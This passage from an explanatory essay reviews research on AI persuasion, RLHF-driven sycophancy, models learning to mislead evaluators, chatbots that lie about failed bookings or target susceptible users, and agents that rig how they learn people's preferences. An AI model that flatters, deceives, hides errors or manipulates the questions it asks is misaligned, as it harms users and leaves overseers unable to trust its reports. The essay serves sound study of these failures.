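The effects also fade. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model gave about 21 pence more than people who had discussed something unrelated, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation can therefore be enough to get a donation or a purchase, but permanently changing someone's politics would probably take repeated conversations.

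### The dispute over personal data

Using personal information had the smallest effect of the changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025. It added 0.43 points, about 5% of the average effect, and no version added as much as one point. Two earlier studies had suggested a larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as their age and politics, and about as persuasive without them. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit a psychological trait, such as extraversion, worked better on people with that trait.

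Differences in study design can explain much of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4 with human debaters, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that had personal information with models that didn't. Only the second comparison directly measures what the information adds. Even if GPT-4 significantly outperforms people only when it has personal data, it may be only slightly more persuasive with the data than without it.

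Matz and colleagues tested written messages, which can't adapt to the reader's responses. In a conversation, a model can personalise its case by asking what the person thinks and answering their objections, even if it starts with no information about them. Matching a message to a trait can also put off people without that trait, as when an advertisement written for extraverts alienates introverts. Comparing the two groups then overstates the benefit of matching, because part of the difference comes from the introverts' negative reaction.

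Sample size also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to estimate the benefit of personal information at between 0.22 and 0.64 points. A study with hundreds of people would usually miss an effect that small, and would tend to overestimate it if it found one.

The large study is therefore the better guide to what such information adds to a political conversation. But its models had only the person's initial opinion, the reasons they gave for it and, in some versions, nine facts such as their age and party. None of this describes how the person makes mistakes. A company that has stored someone's chats and purchases for years could know when they act on impulse and which appeals have worked on them before. None of the three studies gave a language model information like that, so they don't measure how much a model of one person's biases would add.

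### Following honest advice without noticing

The persuaders in these experiments were free to mislead people. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of an AI agent that had to be honest. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether the cooperative should expand or end an advice service for farmers.

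The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure a farm's productivity, and each had two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly for that answer, not to tamper with the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer.

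The analysts chose the agent's answer in 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About 86% of analysts therefore chose a given answer when the coin favoured it, compared with about 14% when the coin favoured the alternative. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier flips predicted 82% of the recommendations correctly, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

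When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The analysts may not have made a mistake by following the agent, since either answer was defensible and going along did them little harm. In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) calls the task relatively low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence when they care less about the outcome. That would fit the bandit experiments, in which people started with no reason to prefer either square.

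The analysts also had good reason to trust the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. Deferring to an agent that helps this much is generally sensible, and someone who controls the agent's slant can exploit that habit without knowing anything about cognitive bias.

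But some of the deference is harder to defend. Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. Cornelißen compares the agent's influence to anchoring, because in 77% of decisions it stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and the analysts often didn't ask. Leaving out the case for the other choice is a familiar sales technique, and it worked here without any model of the individual analyst.

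People also overlooked such influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents relied on manipulated asking prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted it, but most of the estate agents insisted they had used their professional judgement.

This kind of influence can also happen without anyone planning it. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to argue for, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts use the same agent, they may reach the same conclusions and mistake this for independent agreement.

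### Weaknesses that favour a machine

People may also resist a machine less than they would resist another person, which would help a chatbot persuade them even if its developers didn't know about the effect. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI chatbot. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Participants in pilot studies saw AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance, so people may have seen little point in arguing with it.

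Other weaknesses take some knowledge to exploit, though not necessarily much. Li and Yin trained a model of users' decisions and used it to find misleading explanations. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, used a cruder method. They had a language model write explanations in various styles, some supporting wrong answers, and showed them to more than 200 people. Participants reported nearly the same trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations as in right answers with ordinary ones.

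The most effective misleading explanations sounded as if an expert had written them. They cited sources or statistics, kept a neutral tone and used the kind of reasoning that suited the subject. Trust dropped sharply when the style didn't fit the subject. People were easiest to mislead on hard questions and in fields such as medicine and business, where they had to take facts on trust, and harder to mislead in mathematics and law, where they could follow the logic themselves.

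This is a real weakness, but it comes from a reasonable rule, since expert-sounding explanations usually do come from people who know the subject. The rule fails when a machine can easily make any answer sound expert. Participants became less trusting after repeatedly catching bad explanations, as the students did in the trivia game, but a run of honest explanations restored their trust. The study also measured what people said about their trust, which may not match how they would act on a doctor's or a broker's advice.

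### How well do language models predict human error?

Persuading people by exploiting their errors requires knowing what those errors are. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared the predictions of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B with a large set of human decisions. The models' predictions were close to those of expected value theory, in which people multiply each possible gain by its probability and choose the option with the highest total.

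Suppose someone can choose between $45 for certain and an even chance of winning $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so a model based on expected value predicts that people will take it, although many would choose the $45. Such a model also wouldn't predict the appeal of long shots, as prospect theory does, so someone relying on it would miss an easy way to sell lottery tickets.

Liu and colleagues also found that when language models infer what someone wants from their choices, the models' conclusions closely match people's. People, too, tend to assume that others choose rationally. So the models seem to have learned how people explain one another's behaviour better than they have learned how people behave. This is a problem for reward inference, because a model that reads choices this way would conclude from the vending machine's records, as most of us would, that the customer likes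 crisps.

The models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may predict people better. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models experiments designed by psychologists and economists to reveal human biases. On questions of preference, such as attitudes to risk, larger and more advanced models answered more like people. On questions of belief, such as judging probabilities, the advanced models often answered rationally. The experiments tested the models' own answers, not their predictions about people. But if a model predicted people's behaviour from its own answers, a more advanced one might predict their dislike of risk better and still underestimate their mistakes about probability.

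Training on general text also seems to be a poor substitute for training on records of what people do. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) notes that the internal representations of an early 65-billion-parameter Llama model predicted risky choices poorly until researchers trained it further on human decisions. Centaur's large improvement over the Llama model it was built from likewise came from training on 10 million recorded choices.

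Language models can out-argue world champions while misjudging how people choose between gambles. The simplest explanation is that most of their persuasive power doesn't depend on predicting people's errors. They can quickly produce more relevant claims than people can check. Still, choosing between gambles is very different from changing one's mind about immigration. A model could predict the first poorly and the second well, because its training text is full of arguments and people's replies to them.

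The results from the trained predictor give some support to both views. The predictor made open models clearly more persuasive, so knowing how people respond does help a model persuade. It helped commercial models much less, perhaps because they had already learned the same things in training. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest instead that these models write such similar replies each time that the predictor had little to choose from. The predictor also learned only from changes of opinion on political issues. Developers train their chatbots on a far more general kind of response, whether people liked the answer, and this can teach a model to flatter them.

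## Can training on human feedback teach a system to exploit human error?

The usual way to train a chatbot on people's reactions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the chatbot's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because raters make mistakes, the reward model learns to predict those mistakes along with their sound judgements. The chatbot may therefore learn feedback gaming, which means earning high ratings by exploiting raters' errors instead of doing the task well. This can happen even if nobody supplies a model of human bias or wants to manipulate anyone.

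### How a rater's error becomes a habit

Suppose someone who wants a loan asks a chatbot whether they have added up the repayments correctly, and they haven't. One answer points out the mistake and another confirms the wrong total. A rater then scores both answers. Each rating is the quality of the answer plus the rater's error, which tends to favour answers that agree with the user.

| Answer | Quality | Rater's error | Rating |
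|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Confirms the wrong total | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of RLHF. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(kr), where r is the answer's rating and k is how strongly training favours high ratings, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the chatbot confirmed the wrong total 20% of the time before training, it will do so 29% of the time at k = 1, 65% at k = 4 and 97% at k = 10. If the rater had made no error, training at k = 1 would have cut the 20% to about 3%.

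Raters' errors seem to lean one way. If they went in all directions, they would largely cancel out over many raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human ratings. Leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

A reward model trained on human ratings learns to predict many of the effects of the raters' biases, but it can't separate them from the effects of quality. Training can still teach a chatbot to exploit those biases, because it only requires a prediction of which response raters would prefer.

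Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models score wrong answers higher than right ones. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers to those prompts increased sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. On the other prompts, which were the majority, it made sycophancy less common.

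Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is therefore worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as users do when they click a thumbs-up.

### Learning to look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote programs. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct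 judgements.

The evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after RLHF, although the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often the evaluators judged a wrong output to be correct.

| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
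| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question-answering models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators tried. Wen and colleagues had built a rudimentary bias model into the programming model's training. They had observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. The model's faulty programs then also passed tests that evaluators had written themselves and that had not been used in training.

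In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on the question-answering results. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could not check whether an answer was correct. The system being trained therefore had little chance of answering correctly, and training could only teach it to sound correct.

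When Chandna and colleagues gave both networks the full passage and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of gaming. With the newer model and the old, shortened passages, accuracy barely rose above chance, but they still saw no gaming, so the original effect seems to have been fragile. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests on people. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

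Wen's team defends the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that such training often cuts inputs short, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. This setup reasonably represents tasks too hard for both the model and its judges, but it poorly represents ordinary training, which the original paper said it was studying. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, even with the passage available, so a model rewarded for seeming right can fool people, but the experiment doesn't show that RLHF usually produces such a model.

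*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a milder version of the same pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating. On political questions, the model also used about 9.8% more weasel words and more often misled people with true statements, which is called paltering.

### Telling susceptible users apart

A chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the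 chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users tell a therapy chatbot that they are tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and reward it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, even though it started from a safety-trained model.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background notes implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, while everyone else's implied independence. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. It even treated two users differently when their descriptions were nearly identical apart from these traits. The result also held when the two groups' notes differed in ways other than gullibility.

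So few users can have this effect because a chatbot that can identify them gains by treating them differently and loses nothing with everyone else. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and the other 98% do the reverse. Honest advice for all earns an average of 0.96, and encouragement for all earns −0.96. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it rewards earns 1. Nobody gave this chatbot a model of human weakness, but it learned which users respond to what, which is the part a manipulator needs.

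The obvious safeguards had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harm in the therapy scenario, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

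The main weakness of this study is that its users were simulated and designed to give ratings that were easy to exploit. Real people who are easily led may show it less clearly and rate less consistently. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of users rate this way, which seems plausible, but nobody knows how strong the effect would be with real users. Both this experiment and Wen's used small models that are now more than two years old. A more capable model might be better at spotting susceptible people, and might also be better at recognising what its developer wants if the developer penalises harmful answers.

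### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with real users. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

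The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none that could delay a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the model in an A/B test. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The A/B test counted the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had used in training, so it was likely to share any errors in those ratings.

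GPT‑4o's sycophancy is the best-documented case of training on feedback going wrong in a widely used product, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account, and the company had changed several things at once. It says only that user ratings probably amplified the problem. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with bad advice they never recognise as bad.

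### When raters judge correctly

Human feedback can also teach a model unwanted behaviour even when raters judge every answer correctly. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that a comparison records which answer is better but not why. They deliberately built models whose better answers also tended to carry an unwanted bias, such as promoting a brand or overusing the word "AI". A language model, whose verdicts broadly matched those of people in a survey, judged the answers and preferred the biased ones for their quality. The reward model learned to reward the bias too, and after training, the share of answers containing "AI" had risen from 19% to nearly 100%.

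In a further test, the bias still spread when only 5% of the comparisons linked it to quality. The countermeasures Hahm and colleagues tried either failed or lost some of the improvement in quality. They leave open whether such a link between quality and bias would arise in a model if nobody had built it in. The raters in this case judged the answers' quality correctly, and the error lay in what the reward model learned from their judgements, so a model of the raters' errors would not have solved the problem.

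### Recommenders and changing tastes

Recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products for each user, learn from similar feedback. Much of it is clicks and viewing time, which record impulses as well as considered preferences. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that users' feedback also can't reflect anything the system didn't show them.

A recommender can also raise its ratings by changing what people like. In 2022, Carroll and other researchers simulated systems that made users easier to satisfy by shifting their tastes. Williams and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training on user feedback creates an incentive to influence people.

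A system could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a user with broad tastes clicks on 5 of the 10 videos they see each day. If the system shows only angry political clips, they click on 4 a day for the first 20 days, then acquire a taste for them and click on 8. Over 100 days, the varied selection gets 500 clicks and the angry one gets 720. A system that maximises each day's clicks separately will keep the selection varied, because switching would lose a click a day at first, but one that plans 100 days ahead will switch.

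By the end, the user really does like the clips, so clicking on them is no longer a mistake in any simple sense. Correcting for errors of judgement would miss the problem. One proposed remedy is to penalise shifts in taste, but even that requires someone to say which shifts are harmful. The simulations show that the incentive to change users' tastes exists, but not how far any real platform has changed them.

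### Would a better bias model reduce gaming?

If ratings mix quality with error, a reward learner with an accurate model of the error could subtract it. In the loan example, subtracting 2.5 from the flattering answer's rating lowers it to 1, and training then favours the correction. Here, modelling human error accurately would make the system safer.

Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction, which subtracts only enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic than it was before. In the example the correction is 0.5, which makes the two ratings equal and leaves the chatbot confirming the wrong total 20% of the time. Their work on it is theoretical, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which a penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy. The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer has to know which beliefs are false. The developer also needs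 a program that detects agreement, and a chatbot trained against that program may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

Other errors arise because people rate what they believe happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose assigning the feedback to the believed behaviour and not the actual one. In their theory, a rating is the sum, over all the features that matter to the evaluator, of

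(how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (how much they value it)

Suppose an evaluator cares only about whether the grasp is real, is 90% sure that they saw a real one, and gives a rating of 9. Ordinary training assigns the trick 9 points. A learner that accounts for the evaluator's 90% confidence assigns 10 points to a real grasp and none to the trick.

Lang and colleagues had already shown that, without such a correction, ordinary RLHF rewards whatever looks best to evaluators who see only part of what a system does. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if this leads to worse behaviour than the evaluators truly want, the system must be making them overrate its work more than they otherwise would, or trying to keep them from underrating it and sacrificing too much of what they want in the process, or both. For example, an assistant installing software might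 hide error messages, or it might fill the log with details the user doesn't want, to show that it did the job.

Lang and colleagues then used four versions of this software task to test a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong behaviour in all four. The informed learner found the right behaviour in three, though they put one of those successes down to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid the errors. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant has suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't show how much the evaluator would mind the suppression.

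This kind of ambiguity limits any model of evaluators' beliefs, however accurate. For example, an evaluator might assume that tidy programs work and messy ones don't. If they give a tidy program an 8, the learner can infer only that tidiness and working are worth 8 together. To separate the two values, it needs a case where the evaluator believes only one of the features is present, such as a tidy program that they know is broken. If they give that program a 2, tidiness is worth 2 and working is worth 6. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when evaluators' beliefs, across everything they see, vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

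The method also depends on knowing what evaluators believe, and they will often believe different things. Lang and colleagues proved that small mistakes about those beliefs lead to only small mistakes about values, provided that knowing the beliefs exactly would leave no ambiguity about the values. Lang and Forré suggest building the belief model from a language model's internal representations, but they have not tested this.

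More feedback may not reveal the errors to a learner. Biechy and colleagues proved that a simulated user with confirmation bias can settle on a worse option and, with some probability, never leave it. A person stuck this way would keep approving the same bad advice, and a chatbot that agreed with them would make the mistake even harder for them to notice.

For now, it may be easier to prevent some errors than to model them. Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones from people who have seen everything. In the rerun of Wen's experiment, letting both networks read the whole passage raised accuracy from near chance to 72% without any model of the raters. But this won't work for tasks that nobody can check in full, which is where a model of evaluators' beliefs would be most useful. The same model would predict which faults the evaluators will overlook.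 Lang and Forré assume that what evaluators see is fixed in advance, but a learner that could choose what to show or ask them might choose whatever gets it a convenient answer.

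## Can a system rig the questions by which it learns what people want?

An assistant that asks people what they want has to choose how to ask, and that choice can change the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although both figures carry the same information. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites this framing effect alongside research showing that the wording and order of survey questions affect the answers. People pricing an attractive gamble tend to start from the prize and adjust downwards too little, a form of anchoring that Slovic describes in *The Construction of Preference*. Defaults also affect answers, as with the cookie requests in Chile, where most people accepted whatever was already selected. Leading questions, such as "You'd like the premium plan, wouldn't you?", suggest a particular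 answer.

A seller can exploit a bias to sell more crisps, but an assistant that exploits the errors people make when answering its questions also changes its own instructions, which it can then carry out perfectly.

Whether a system has a reason to rig its questions depends on how its developers score it. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) starts from a complete profile of a user, removes the answers step by step, and trains a model to recover them by asking questions. The profile exists before the first question, so a misleading answer would bring the model no closer to it. An assistant scored on fulfilling requests may have a reason to rig its questions.

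### A leading question, worked through

Suppose a person is equally likely to want A or B. Delivering A to someone who wants it is worth 10, delivering B to someone who wants it is worth 4, and delivering the wrong one is worth 0. The assistant can ask a neutral question, which people always answer truthfully, or a leading one. Everyone who wants A still answers A to the leading question, but so do 80% of those who want B. The assistant then delivers whatever the person said.

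With the neutral question, half of people say A and half say B, so the assistant's expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. This is true whether the score depends on the answer or on the true preference, because the two always agree.

With the leading question, they can disagree:

| Person wants | Person says | Share of people | Score on stated answer | Score on true preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
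| A | A | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| B | A | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| B | B | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | | 9.4 | 5.4 |

An assistant scored on stated answers will therefore ask the leading question, while one scored on true preferences will ask the neutral one. Asking the leading question instead of the neutral one raises the first assistant's score by 2.4 and leaves the person 1.6 worse off. Its records contain only requests and matching deliveries.

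To plan this, the assistant needs a model of how people answer. If it assumes that people always answer truthfully, it expects half of them to say A whatever the wording, so it calculates 7 for both questions and has no reason to prefer the leading one. It can predict the advantage only if its model includes the 80% figure. The assistant could also try both questions on many people and keep the one that scores better, but a record of how each wording performs is already a simple model of how people answer.

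The same figure can also correct the error. Of every 100 people who hear the leading question, 90 say A, and 50 of those 90 want A. A learner that accounts for this will take the answer "A" to mean a 56% chance that the person wants A, and the answer "B" to mean that the person certainly wants B. Its expected score from the leading question falls to 5.4, so it asks the neutral question.

The correction doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the designers build in a guess that the leading question misleads 40% of those who want B, while the assistant has learned from experience that it misleads 80%. By the designers' scoring, the assistant expects 6.8 from the leading question, still less than 7. But if the designers had guessed 20%, it would expect 7.9 and ask the leading question. In this example, the assistant gains by rigging if the designers' guess is below about 36%. A correction that the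 designers fixed in advance can therefore stop preventing rigging as the assistant improves its model of people.

Designers can also use wording to make answers easier to interpret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests questions that encourage people to judge the way the learning algorithm assumes they do. For example, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" is meant to draw attention to both where a vehicle ends up and what it earns on the way. The purpose is benign, but the method relies on knowing how wording changes people's answers.

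### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem in general terms, for an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. A history, h, is the full record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function R a probability, P(R | h), for every history. One such rule is "people want whatever they say they want".

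A learning process is uninfluenceable if it only ever discovers facts that the agent's actions can't change. Let μ (mu) stand for an environment, which includes how each person would answer each question. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule, P(R | μ), determines the goal from the environment alone and

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over all possible environments. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns about μ, but not what μ is. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable process. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour does not, because it can write the note itself.

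A process is unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with is the same for every plan, at every point in the interaction. Otherwise it is riggable. In the example above, let R_A be the reward function of someone who wants A, and R_B that of someone who wants B. For a learner that takes answers at face value, the average is 0.5 R_A + 0.5 R_B if it asks the neutral question and 0.9 R_A + 0.1 R_B if it asks the leading one, so its process is riggable. For the learner that corrects for the leading question, the average is 0.5 R_A + 0.5 R_B with either question.

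*Learning and manipulating learning*, an introduction to the same work, warns that even a system that starts with a prior and updates it on evidence may be able to manipulate the learning process. Updating is safe only if the evidence is about something the system can't change.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of whichever parent the child asks. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child picks a career by picking a parent. If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable.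 The child expects an even chance of each career whichever parent they ask, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the outcome.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average conclusions, and therefore the same best plan. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* adds that the uninfluenceable version remains stable when the agent receives extra information. A process that is merely unriggable can become riggable when the agent gets a better model of people. In the career example, a child who can't predict the parents' answers can't rig the process, but one who finds out in advance that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" can.

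An influenceable process can also go wrong without being riggable. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal without changing the side it will play. Each goal still has an even chance, so the average is unchanged, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

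### Giving up reward under every goal

A rigging agent may even choose an action that is worse under every goal it might have. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Banking is worth 10 to the child if banking is the goal, medicine is worth 1 if medicine is the goal, and asking the mother subtracts 1 in either case.

| Choice | Score if the goal is banking | Score if the goal is medicine | Goal the child adopts | Score the child gets |
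|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banking | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Medicine | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point higher than asking the mother, whichever goal is right. The child still asks the mother, because the answer also determines which goal is used to score the choice. An agent that knows all these numbers gives up that point knowingly.

A riggable process doesn't always lead to such a sacrifice. Without the penalty, for example, the agent loses no reward by asking the mother. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best plan sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the candidate goals with others, preserving averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. An agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

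They also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent learned never to ask. Without an answer, its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 by that goal. By the correct goal it scored −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. An assistant can therefore rig its instructions by not asking a question whose answer it can predict.

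In another version, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". The agent could already predict the mother's answer, but it walked to her to get it before going back for the money. This earned it 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned it 9.9.

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns a reward for letting in users who know a password. Such a bot has a reason to tell users the password while asking them for it. (Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with whatever supplies it.)

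Armstrong and colleagues' agents operated on a grid of twelve squares and started with the right probabilities for the parents' answers. A real assistant would have to learn how people respond, and its developers might notice an odd question. The obvious precaution is to use a learning process that the assistant can't influence. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, and most people would rather be able to correct an assistant as they go.

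### When there is no preference to find

The leading-question example assumes that the person wanted A or B before anyone asked. In "The Construction of Preference," Slovic describes three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic argues that many preferences are like the third umpire's calls, especially in complex and unfamiliar decisions such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment. In a later book of the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

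In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets. The safe bet had 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 of losing 24. The long shot had 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers had to choose, about half took each bet. When they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet.

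An assistant that profits from long shots could therefore ask people to price the bets, and one that profits from safe bets could ask them to choose. Neither question is false or leading, and it is hard to say which is neutral. The effect also appears outside gambling. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When others filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, their answers implied that only 4% would choose the one that saved more lives.

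The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to address 13 possible objections, but these reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to answer consistently, but this doesn't show that they had a consistent preference at the start.

To check whether an answer reflects anything stable, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking again later, in different words and in a different order. A genuine preference should stay the same across these changes, predict what the person does and fit their related attitudes. They cite research from 1964 in which people's answers to some political questions, asked months apart, were close to random.

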